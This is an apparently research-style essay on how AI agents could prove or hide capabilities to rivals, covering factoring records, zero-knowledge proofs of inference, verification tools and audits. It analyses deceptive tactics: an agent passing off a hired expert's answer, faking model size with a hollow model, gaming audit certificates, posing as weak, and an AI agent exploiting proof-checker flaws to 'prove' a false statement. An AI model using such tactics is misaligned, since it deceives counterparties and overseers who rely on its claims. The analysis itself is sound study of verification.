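An agent with an internet connection can pass a task to a specialist or a stronger model and return the answer as its own. That answer is as correct, and as unlikely to be a lucky guess, as one the agent worked out itself, so the first two conditions don't rule out delegation. Using a fresh task doesn't either.

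An answer may reveal little about its origin, as a factoring record from early September 2026 shows. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is one of a series of numbers that the security company RSA published as a challenge, each the product of two secret primes. The next day, Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that one division confirmed the claim. It was unclear how Lu had found the number. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke, and reports conflicted about whether Cognition's AI agent Devin had helped. Hall guessed that Lu had tested random primes one at a time, a method with no realistic chance of success on a number that size.

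Lu published a technical description six days after the post. According to kjfriedo's news item on the Czech site Root.cz, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu had used a known algorithm and about 4,900 days of processor time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Devin agents had helped to write and tune the code and to organise the computation. None of this could be inferred from the 130 digits alone, because they would be the same if someone had found them by hand.

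To make sure the agent didn't hire an expert to do the task, a checker has to control the test conditions as well as the task itself. The checker can cut the agent's network connection or ask for a proof that a particular model computed the output.

#### How much one answer proves

If all four conditions hold and the agent succeeds in a single attempt at one random task, the checker can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is at least 5%, because an agent with a lower rate would fail more than 95% of the time. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the agent would need 29 successes in a row.

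One success proves that an agent can sometimes do a task, but is little evidence that it can do so dependably. For some purposes, the probability of success doesn't need to be high. A company loses its trade secrets after one successful intrusion, however many failed before it.

### The factoring of RSA-896

On 19 September 2026, 16 days after Lu's post, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored a larger challenge number with help from Claude, the company's AI model. The number, RSA-896, is 896 bits long, or 270 decimal digits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors. Any computer can multiply the factors in an instant, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

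Luck can't explain the result. Only two of the roughly 2.9 × 10¹³² primes with 135 digits are right, so a random choice succeeds with probability of about 2⁻⁴³⁹.

RSA-896 technically fails the third condition because the number is much older than Claude. But the condition is meant to exclude stored answers, and no public source held the factors, so Claude could have stored them only if the people who made the number had leaked them. A task can therefore be older than the model if the checker has good reason to think that nobody could have given the model the answer.

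The claim "Claude can factor 896-bit numbers" has trouble meeting the fourth condition. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a fuller account by Weis, identifies the software as CADO-NFS, an established implementation of the best-known method for factoring large numbers. Claude managed the work as low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. Thirty GPU-years in ten days averages about 1,100 GPUs running around the clock.

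Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes Claude's contribution as coordinating computing capacity. Claude did not find a faster algorithm, but its work was still useful, since adapting complicated software to new hardware takes skilled people a long time. But the multiplication proves the combined ability of a researcher, Claude, CADO-NFS and a large fleet of GPUs.

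Under the formal definition, whether Claude can factor the 270-digit number RSA-896 depends on what E includes. If E includes expert supervision, public software and 30 GPU-years, then some e in E leads Claude to the factors, and the capability claim is true. If E allows only a prompt and Claude's own reasoning, the record is no evidence for the claim.

It is harder to tell how much Claude contributed to the success. People had factored large numbers with similar methods before. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, in several months on thousands of computers. To measure Claude's contribution, someone would have to give the same researcher the same software and GPUs without Claude and compare the time taken. The record can't prove the stronger claim that the factoring would have been impossible without Claude, because that is a claim about every other way of doing it.

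### Whose ability matters to an opponent

Different people should care about different parts of the team. Someone whose secrets depend on a 1,024-bit RSA key should care about what the whole team can do, because an attacker would use the GPUs too. According to technews, Weis concluded that many organisations with data centres full of GPUs could now break keys of that length. A company deciding whether to pay for Claude should care about how much Claude adds to a team that already has the rest.

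For a bargaining opponent, the relevant team is the agent with the helpers, tools and computing power it would still have if the talks failed. E should contain the methods that this team could use in the resulting conflict. A demonstration that relies on anything else exaggerates the agent's strength. For example, if an agent proves that it can break codes by using its employer's idle GPUs, but the employer would stay out of the conflict, the proof doesn't show that the agent could break codes during the conflict.

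In the contest over 100 points, a strong A wins a fight with probability 0.7 and a weak A with probability 0.4. Suppose A is strong only while it has access to a rented data centre, and both sides think it has a one-half chance of keeping that access in a fight. A then wins with probability 0.55, so a fight is worth 55 − 10 = 45 points to it, rather than the 60 it would be worth if A were sure to keep access. If B makes the only offer, it doesn't have to offer more than 45, even after a flawless demonstration. A would do better to demonstrate its strength on hardware that it owns, or to show B a rental contract that the owner can't cancel.

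Passing off a hired expert's skill as A's own is still deceptive if we count the whole team, but what A misrepresents depends on whether the expert would also work for A during the conflict. If so, B should treat the expert's skill as part of A's strength, and A has misrepresented only where the skill comes from. If the expert was available for only one afternoon, B has seen an ability that A won't have during the conflict.

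Possible partners make it harder for a weak A to prove that it is weak. A can prove strength with one team that it can really assemble, but to prove weakness it has to rule out hidden skill in its own model and every specialist, program and rented data centre that it could bring in before a fight, including some that may not exist yet. CADO-NFS was available for years before anyone used an AI model to move it onto a fleet of idle GPUs, and an honest list of A's possible methods written in 2025 might well have left this one out.

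## Proving a capability while keeping the model secret

An agent could pass off a hired expert's answer as its own, because a correct answer looks the same whoever found it. The other side could check by running the agent's model itself, but it would need a copy of the weights. The agent may not want to share them, because they were expensive to train or because they might reveal its weak points. Cryptographers have worked on this problem mainly to protect customers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts with a user who asks for one model and can't tell whether a routing service has substituted another to save money. An agent can use the same tools to prove to a rival that its own secret model solved a task.

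### From weight commitment to checked answer

The protocol has five steps:

1. The agent publishes a weight commitment and the model's architecture, which is the layout of its layers without the numbers in them.
2. The other side picks a task the agent could not have foreseen, such as a new product of two secret primes, and sends it with a random number.
3. The agent runs its model on the task and uses the random number wherever the model has to choose among possible next tokens.
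4. The agent sends the answer, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it from this task and this random number.
5. The other side checks the proof, and then checks the answer, here by multiplying the factors.

If the weight commitment were a plain hash, anyone who suspected that the agent was using a public model could hash that model and compare the hashes. Cryptographers therefore mix a secret random value into the commitment so that it reveals nothing about the weights. Luck and colleagues call this property hiding.

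The random number in step 2 prevents hidden retries. An agent that chose its own randomness could keep running a model that succeeds 1% of the time until one run succeeded, and then prove only that run. To prevent this, the system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes the randomness depend on a number that the client supplies.

The proof also has to cover the whole prompt. If the agent could add private text to the task, it could include an expert's answer for the model to copy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets a company hide part of its prompt, but the company must commit to that part in advance, along with the weights. Text the company committed to before seeing the task can't contain the answer.

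*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a provider return the answer at once and the proof later, or only when somebody challenges the result. So a rival that cares about speed could demand an answer within a minute and wait a day for the proof.

### What a valid proof establishes

Let F be the public architecture, C the weight commitment, x the task, r the random number and y the answer. Apart from a negligible chance of error, the checker accepts only if this statement is true:

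∃W: W matches C, and F(W, x, r) = y

The agent proves that there are weights that match the commitment and produce this output from this input. It can do so without revealing the weights because this is an existence claim, and the weights are its witness, the example that makes it true. The method does not carry over to inability claims because they are not existence claims of this kind.

The statement doesn't establish that y is correct, which the other side has to check separately, or that the model would do as well on another task. It also doesn't specify when or on what hardware the agent computed y, so the agent could produce the proof on rented machines that it would lose access to in a conflict. Song describes the equivalent statement in FlashProve-Next as being about possession of a valid record of the computation, regardless of which GPU did the work.

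The proof also does not cover the agent's tools. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of what external tools return. For RSA-896, a proof of inference could have shown that Claude wrote particular commands, but it would not have covered the 30 GPU-years of computing by CADO-NFS.

### How a short proof covers billions of multiplications

Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying large matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. Many proof systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol, which *zkComposer* describes. The prover claims that the values of a polynomial h, added over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables, equal a total H.

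Take h(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so H is 10. The exchange goes like this:

- The prover adds up h over y only, which leaves 8x + 1. The checker confirms that this is 1 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, which makes 10.
- The checker picks a random x, say 5, where 8x + 1 equals 41. The prover sends h(5, y) = 11y + 15. The checker confirms that this is 15 at y = 0 and 26 at y = 1, which makes 41.
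- The checker picks a random y, say 7, where 11y + 15 equals 92. It then works out h(5, 7) directly and gets 70 + 15 + 7 = 92.

If the prover had claimed 11, it would have needed a different straight line in the first round, one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the checker happened to pick that point, the prover would have another false claim to defend in the next round, and the final calculation would expose it. Solberg's system draws these random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so the checker is very unlikely to pick that point.

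The protocol saves no work when the sum has only four terms. With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, but the checker needs only 30 short rounds and one value of h. That value depends on the secret weights, so the prover supplies it, along with evidence that it fits the weight commitment. The proof continues this way through the network, from the output to the input.

To make this a usable proof, the prover replaces the checker's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, which lets it put the whole exchange in a file that anyone can check. It also masks its messages with random values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

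### What the proofs cost in 2026

General-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as simply running the program, according to Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026), in *Jolt Atlas*. Systems built for neural networks have reduced this enormously:

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one inference | 803 s | about 200 KB | yes |
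| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | no |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion active per token | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | 18.8 MB per request | yes |

The zkLLM time comes from Song, and zkLLM's proof size comes from *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026). Solberg gives the figures for the other two systems, except the FlashProve time, which is calculated from its reported speed of about 111 tokens per second.

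Researchers at Anthropic and several universities developed FlashProve. It runs on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that sends each token through only a small part of its network. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives nearly the same range, relative to the time an optimised server needs to read the same text. By default, each proof covers a single new token, the one the model ranks as most likely after the window. An optional setting covers every token of a reply, but to a looser standard.

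A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. However, the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open models.

Progress has been quick. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* presented a design for a 671-billion-parameter model in November 2025, but timed only separate components. The proof for a single matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, more than two days. *zkComposer* measured an earlier system, zkGPT, on the small model GPT-2. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that took 0.095 seconds to compute, about 1,560 times as long. Splitting the proof into pieces that run in parallel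 made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

Most of these figures come from the systems' developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran one prover on a 0.27-billion-parameter model and measured 57.1 tokens per minute on a processor without a GPU. This was 89% of the reported speed, so the reported figure was roughly accurate.

The weight commitment also takes time, because a commitment that works with these proofs is slower to compute than an ordinary hash. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours, but it would only need to be done once.

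#### Why partial proofs don't suit capability claims

Some systems save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Song reports that its proof for the largest model covered 5 of 163 blocks and took 1,259 seconds.

FlashProve-Next also checks a random sample of the work. If a share σ of the work is bad, k random checks find some of it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half, 105 checks miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is small enough to stop a cheat who prepares 2⁶⁴ versions of the proof hoping one will pass. But bad work below the threshold can pass every time, so at the default threshold a provider could replace just under half the tokens of each reply. Song accepts this because the system targets providers who swap whole models to save money, and such a swap affects nearly all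 the work.

This gap makes the proof inadequate for a capability claim, because a weak agent could have its own model write a long reply and paste in an expert's factors of a 20-digit number, which take up only a few tokens. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and still leaves room for those few tokens. To prove an ability, the proof must cover every token on which the answer depends.

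#### The distance to frontier models

Llama 4 Maverick dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026, whose sizes are unpublished. The length of an agent's output is a more serious obstacle than the size of the model. An agent that works on a problem for hours can produce millions of tokens, while FlashProve's measurements are for windows of 1,024.

Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. At that length, about half of the work is attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, and this work grows with the square of the length. If the other half grows in proportion to the length, a proof for a million-token text would take one GPU about nine days. More GPUs would shorten that time, but nobody has published such a proof.

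The extra computing that proofs require matters less to a bargaining agent than to a company. A company with millions of requests a day can't use 70 times as much computing on each one, so Song suggests proving about 1% of responses. An agent that wants to convince one rival may need only ten proofs, and could use a great deal of computing on each if the stakes were high.

Another weakness of these systems also matters less here. FlashProve and Sable prove statements about an integer version of the model, because ordinary inference uses rounded decimals whose last digits can vary with the hardware. Sable's 32-billion-parameter integer version has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. That is a problem for a customer who wants to know what the company ran. But an agent that wants to prove an ability can answer with the integer version. That is one way to use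 the model, so if it succeeds, the capability claim is proved. If converting the model to integers reduces its accuracy, the agent is more capable than the proof shows.

### A small model that passes as a large one

An agent might also try to impress a rival with the size of its model. The architecture is public and the proof is valid for that architecture, so the parameter count appears to be cryptographically proven.

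Gong and colleagues show that a proof that a large architecture gives a particular answer doesn't mean much. A dishonest company can declare a large architecture and choose weights that make most of the computation have no effect, so the model is equivalent to a much smaller one. The company then serves its customers with the small model. When someone asks for a proof, it gives a valid proof that the large architecture with the committed weights produces the same answer.

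The cryptography correctly establishes that some weights fit the equations. The mistake is to conclude that a model with many parameters must have used them all to good effect. Gong and colleagues found this mistake in explanations for the public. The glossary of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, describes such a certificate as containing the model's size and parameters and confirming that the computation took place.

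In the contest over 100 points, suppose B believes that any agent with a 400-billion-parameter model is strong. A weak A could declare that size, prove that its model produced ten trivial answers, and get an offer of 60 points instead of 30. The trick doesn't work if B asks for solutions to new problems that only a strong model can solve, because the hollow model gives the same answers as the small model.

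The attack applies only where the weights are private. Gong and colleagues say that tests of behaviour or comparisons with known models might expose a large exaggeration, but they did not study how well these checks work. Parameter count is an unreliable guide to capability even when reported honestly. Llama 4 Maverick uses only 4% of its parameters for any one token, and Gong and colleagues note that performance does not rise in proportion to size.

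### A high score on known questions

Proofs about single answers can be combined into a proof about a score. South and colleagues bundle proofs for every question in a test set to show that a model with a given weight hash reaches the stated result. Users who later doubt an answer can demand proof that it came from a model with the same hash. When researchers publish a high benchmark score for a new architecture but keep its weights private, South and colleagues say the bundle proves that a model exists that achieves this performance on this evaluation.

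Such a model may exist only because someone built it for the test. Luck and colleagues, for example, got a model certified at over 99% accuracy even though it scored under 30% on new data. The weight commitment didn't prevent this, because the attack didn't involve switching models after the audit. They also used standard statistical tests to compare the forged training data with the audit data, and the tests did not reveal the forgery. The attacks also worked for certificates of fairness and privacy.

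Luck and colleagues recommend fresh, independent test data, which would have exposed this model even in a short test. A model that is right 30% of the time has about a 6 in a million chance of solving ten new tasks in a row. They conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public dataset or reuses questions that the model's owner largely learned in an earlier audit. A bargaining agent should therefore expect to need new tasks and new proofs for each rival that doesn't trust the earlier tests.

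If A draws the tasks, it can pick ones it has already solved, and if B draws them, it can look for A's weaknesses. To prevent this, they can agree on a distribution of tasks beforehand and then each publish a commitment to a random number. Once both have revealed their numbers, the sum determines which tasks are drawn, so neither can steer the draw alone.

If a hash of the weight commitment determines the tasks, A can cheat by preparing many commitments to the same model, each with a different secret random value, and publishing the one that leads to the easiest tasks. Song points out a related weakness in *Seal, Then Sample*, whose prototype picks the parts to prove by a local calculation. A cheating prover needs only 12.5 milliseconds to search for a convenient selection, so the system needs a source of randomness that the prover can't control.

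### Cheaper ways to prove an ability

All of this effort goes into showing which model produced an answer. If a rival cares only about what the agent and its helpers can do together, the agent can leave the model out of the proof.

The simplest way to prove a capability without revealing the model is to show the answer. Weis needed no special cryptography to convince people that someone had factored RSA-896, since anyone could multiply the two factors and check the result. This takes almost no effort, but it makes the answer public. That does no harm when the answer is the factors of a challenge number, but if it is a flaw in a rival's defences, the rival would repair it.

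An agent can also prove that it possesses an answer without showing it. Suppose A has factored a large number N and wants to convince B without revealing the factors. Finding square roots among remainders modulo N is easy for someone who knows the factors, and about as hard as factoring N for anyone else. B squares a random number, divides by N and sends A the remainder v. A can work out a root s, but if it sent s to B, B could use it to find the factors with probability one half. They do this instead:

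1. A picks a new random number r and sends the remainder of r².
2. B tosses a coin.
3. If the coin shows heads, A reveals r. If it shows tails, A reveals the remainder of r × s.
4. B squares what it received. The result should be the remainder of r² after heads, and of r² × v after tails.

For a small example, let N be 77 and v be 23. A root is s = 10, since 100 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. If A picks r = 4, it sends 16. After heads, it reveals 4, whose square is 16. After tails, it reveals 4 × 10 = 40. The square of 40 is 1,600, which leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 77, as does 16 × 23 = 368.

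An agent that doesn't know s can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because it could then compute s from the two answers, just as 40 divided by 4 is 10. It therefore passes each round with probability one half, and all 40 rounds with probability less than one in a trillion. B learns nothing about s, since it sees only random numbers and could have written a similar record alone by choosing the coin's result first.

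Other solutions may lack such a convenient structure, but a general-purpose proof system can handle any test that a program can run. If checking a solution takes a millisecond, the overhead that Benno and colleagues give implies a proving time of between 100 seconds and 17 minutes. The proof covers only the check, so the proving time does not depend on how long the agent took to find the solution. The proof also does not show where the solution came from, and would be equally valid if the agent had bought it from an expert.

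An agent that needs to show origin can save money by relying on trust. Some GPUs can run a model in a protected mode and sign a statement about what ran, but B has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song reports that this mode slows one common chip by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Alternatively, A can give its weights to a neutral party that runs the model on B's task and reports the result. This costs little more than the computation, but A has to trust that party with its weights, and B has to trust the report.

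### When the claim itself is secret

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, but the statement must be public so that the verifier can check the proof against it. Sometimes the statement alone is too dangerous to publish.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

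If the weaknesses had let the companies break keys, they could have broken a few challenge keys and published the results, as Weis did, but that would have identified the algorithm. If a weakness reduces the computation an attack needs but the attack is still impractical, the company has no broken key to show. It could in principle prove in zero knowledge that it has a formal proof of the weakness, one that a proof-checking program accepts. But the theorem would be public, and it would also identify the algorithm.

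A government agency can check a claim in private and publish only part of it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. The companies also supported their claim by moving up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Investors took the news seriously, and *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, 2026) reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, although according to the Financial Times the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

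Someone who distrusts the agency can't repeat its check, but anyone with a computer can multiply two factors or run the checker of a zero-knowledge proof. The agency's confirmation also covers less than the companies' announcement. It establishes that the discovery is valid, but the mathematics can't show how the models and the researchers divided the work, just as the factors of RSA-896 don't show how much Claude contributed.

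For two rival agents, the hard part is finding a third party that both trust. The third party must report honestly to the side that wants proof and must not use the secret against the side that reveals it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the strong country keeps inspectors out because it fears such misuse.

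## What a proof of inability would have to show

A strong country could prove its strength by showing its army to an inspector whom both sides trusted. The inspector would help a weak country less, because finding a small army in the barracks doesn't rule out a larger one elsewhere.

An AI agent that wants others to believe it is weak has to show three things. The first is that no method in E, the set of elicitation methods that count, brings its disclosed model to the threshold. The second is that it has no other model that would do better. The third is that both statements will stay true for as long as the other side relies on them. Formal verification, resource limits and testing mostly address the disclosed model.

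### Proving a claim about every input

Verification tools try to prove universal claims about neural networks. The user specifies a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The tool may prove that every input in the set leads to such an output, find a counterexample (an input that doesn't), or run out of time. If the property is "this output does not solve the task", a proof shows that the network can't solve the task from any input in the set, while a counterexample is an input from which it can.

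The tools calculate with ranges of values because they could never finish testing inputs one at a time. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 3 and the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and a tool has to prove that y never reaches 2. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose, so the tool splits the inputs at x = 1. Below 1, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. Above 1, the ReLUs leave x and x − 1 unchanged, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together, these two calculations prove that y stays below 2 for all of the infinitely many inputs.

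Larger networks need more splits. Deciding such claims is coNP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each ReLU node.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in the field's annual contest. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It did not settle the other 209. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled.

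The instances come in sets called benchmarks. These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that each property covers | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | small changes to one photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | small changes to one image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to one image | 0 | 36 | 9 |
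| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five readings from an aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state of a simple control system, within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The largest network has 138 million parameters but is not the hardest, because the claims about it are narrow. Each claim is about whether changing the pixels of a single photograph can make the network misclassify it. The cersyve claims are much broader and cover the whole permitted input space, but those networks have at most six inputs.

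The ViT benchmark is the closest to language models because it uses transformers, the type of network most language models are based on. Its two networks have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of small images correctly. A language model with 400 billion parameters is more than five million times as large. It also produces text one token at a time, so a claim about its answers concerns thousands of runs of the network, each depending on the ones before.

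Researchers have begun to apply these methods to parts of small language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how far the simplified stand-ins used to interpret a model's layers can depart from the real layers when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. An attack that finds one bad sentence gives a lower bound on the largest error, but an upper bound requires a verification tool. They worked on GPT-2 one layer at a time because the tools "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also certifies properties of individual attention layers in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

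A rival without access to the weights is in a worse position. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a tool that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of permitted inputs, which is around 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ for prompts of 1,000 tokens. The paper recommends restricting the claim to inputs with a simple structure, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar. That could suit an agent that only receives standard forms, but not one in a conflict, where an opponent can type anything.

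Even a proof about every prompt would not cover further training, which changes the weights. NNV, one of the tools in the competition, can handle some changes to a network's weights. A claim that no affordable training run would give a large model some ability is far broader, because training can change all the weights at once.

### When a tool wrongly reports a proof

Verification tools have bugs, and a false report that no counterexample exists is harder to catch than a false counterexample. VNN-COMP's rules allow for this difference. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A tool that reports that the property holds doesn't have to produce anything. It receives 10 points, or loses 150 if another tool finds a counterexample.

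Even checking a counterexample is complicated, because computers round their results. If the output falls short of a violation by 0.0001 or less, the tool that found the input keeps its points, but the organisers don't treat the input as proof that other tools were wrong.

The ViT results show that this system can miss unsound proofs. The tool ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which an attack found a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the remaining cases may not expose unsound tools. In 2023 another tool, Marabou, also reported proving every property in this benchmark, but its result later turned out to be unsound. ACT's result may well be correct, but we can't tell from the score alone.

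To test for such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They picked an input close to an ordinary example and trained the network to misclassify it, while training it to classify other nearby inputs correctly, even under attack. They then searched for the planted input with strong attacks, one of which made 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each. They kept only the planted inputs that every attack missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also included examples with no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

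Any tool that reports a proof for one of the 206 cases has a bug. Zhou and colleagues found such reports from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared software library that mishandled one type of layer when its settings were unusual, and the library's developers fixed the problem. Marabou reported proofs for 90% and 100% of the false properties on the two vision transformers, and the exact cause remained unknown.

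The same 206 cases show how little a failed search proves. In each one, millions of attack steps missed an input that had the forbidden effect. An agent could offer an equally long record of failed attacks as evidence that it is weak.

The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. Vibecheck solved 53 with no penalties, and α,β-CROWN solved 59 with one penalty. NeuralSAT had eight penalties, although a penalty can also mean that a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists, and some tools can already produce one. Without one, anyone who relies on the report has to trust the tool.

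Kang and Kim list four conditions that a checkable proof still depends on: the program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the formal statement expresses what people meant, and the system in use matches the one in the proof. As a recent failure of the first condition, they cite Lean, a widely used proof checker that needed repairs in 2026 after AI systems found flaws in its core. An OpenAI agent had used one of these flaws to produce two "proofs" of a false statement. Such flaws are a particular problem for inability claims, because a strong agent that wants to look weak might find one and use it.

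### Convincing a checker through questions and answers

Most complexity theorists expect that some true coNP claims have no short written proof. But a prover can convince a checker of any true coNP claim if the checker can ask random questions. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed this around 1990 with the sumcheck protocol, which many proofs of inference use for sums.

Any coNP claim translates into the claim that no choice of true and false values satisfies a certain logical formula. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x) and (not y)", which nothing satisfies. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and replace "not x" with 1 − x, "x or y" with x + y − xy, and "and" with multiplication. This gives the polynomial

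h(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

It equals 1 for each choice that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other choice. Added up over all four choices, it therefore counts the solutions, and the inability claim becomes the claim that the total is 0. The exchange goes like this:

- The prover adds up h over y only and sends x − x². The checker confirms that this is 0 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, which makes 0.
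- The checker picks a random x, say 5, where x − x² equals −20. The prover sends h(5, y) = −4(5 − 4y)(1 − y). The checker confirms that this is −20 at y = 0 and 0 at y = 1, which makes −20.
- The checker picks a random y, say 7, where the prover's expression equals −552. It then works out h(5, 7) from the formula and also gets −552.

In practice, both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable. A prover that falsely claimed a total of 0 would almost certainly fail the last comparison.

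The checker's work grows slowly with the number of variables, but the prover has to sum over every combination of their values. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and a formula that describes a language model would have far more variables. A proof of inference is practical because the prover sums products that the model had to calculate anyway, whereas a proof that no prompt works also has to account for all the prompts that nobody ran. The known general protocols need a prover that can count the solutions of a formula, which most complexity theorists think is harder than finding one.

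Keeping the weights secret adds little to this problem. Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 1988 that every claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one, if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already assumes they exist. Shamir then extended interactive proofs to every claim a computer can decide with a reasonable amount of memory, which includes inability claims about the secret weights behind a commitment. So an agent that could prove its inability in the open could, in principle, also prove it without revealing its model.

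### Missing memory, computing power and information

Some inabilities follow from what an agent lacks, however capable its model is. If a task needs a random 40-digit number that the agent has never received any information about, each guess has a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of being right. No prompt, tool or training method improves that chance, so one argument covers all of E. The agent then only has to prove that it doesn't have the number, but this is also a universal claim, because it could have a copy anywhere.

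Limits on computing power give a less certain bound. Factoring RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, so an agent with ten GPUs would need about three years to repeat the job. This estimate assumes that the agent has no faster method. That is a universal claim about algorithms, and nobody has proved that factoring must be slow.

Memory is easier to test. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed "proofs of secure erasure" for small devices such as sensors. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its writable memory, then sends a key after the data. The device has to use the key to calculate a hash of the data and return it. Without the key, the device can't calculate the hash as the data arrives, so it has to store everything. Random data can't be compressed, so storing it overwrites whatever was in the memory before.

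The method assumes that the checker knows how much memory the device has and that the device can't contact another machine during the test. An AI agent could use the same idea to limit what it keeps on a server. Suppose the server can store 500 gigabytes and the agent's disclosed model takes up 400. A checker could fill the remaining 100 gigabytes with random data, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the server still has the disclosed model and returns the right hash, it has no room for a second large model. But the test covers only that server at that moment, and the agent could load another model as soon as the connection is back.

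Deshpande and Kalai asked in 2018 whether someone can prove that they don't know something. Their "proofs of ignorance" let a prover create a new problem and show that it doesn't know the solution. A simplified version uses remainders after division by 23. Everyone agrees on a public number, say 8, generated so that nobody knows which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8. The prover picks a number, say 3, and multiplies 8 by 5³. The product leaves the remainder 11, and the prover publishes 3 and 11. If the prover knew which power of 5 leaves the remainder 11, it could subtract 3 from the exponent and solve the public problem. Nobody can solve the public problem, so the prover doesn't know the solution to its own.

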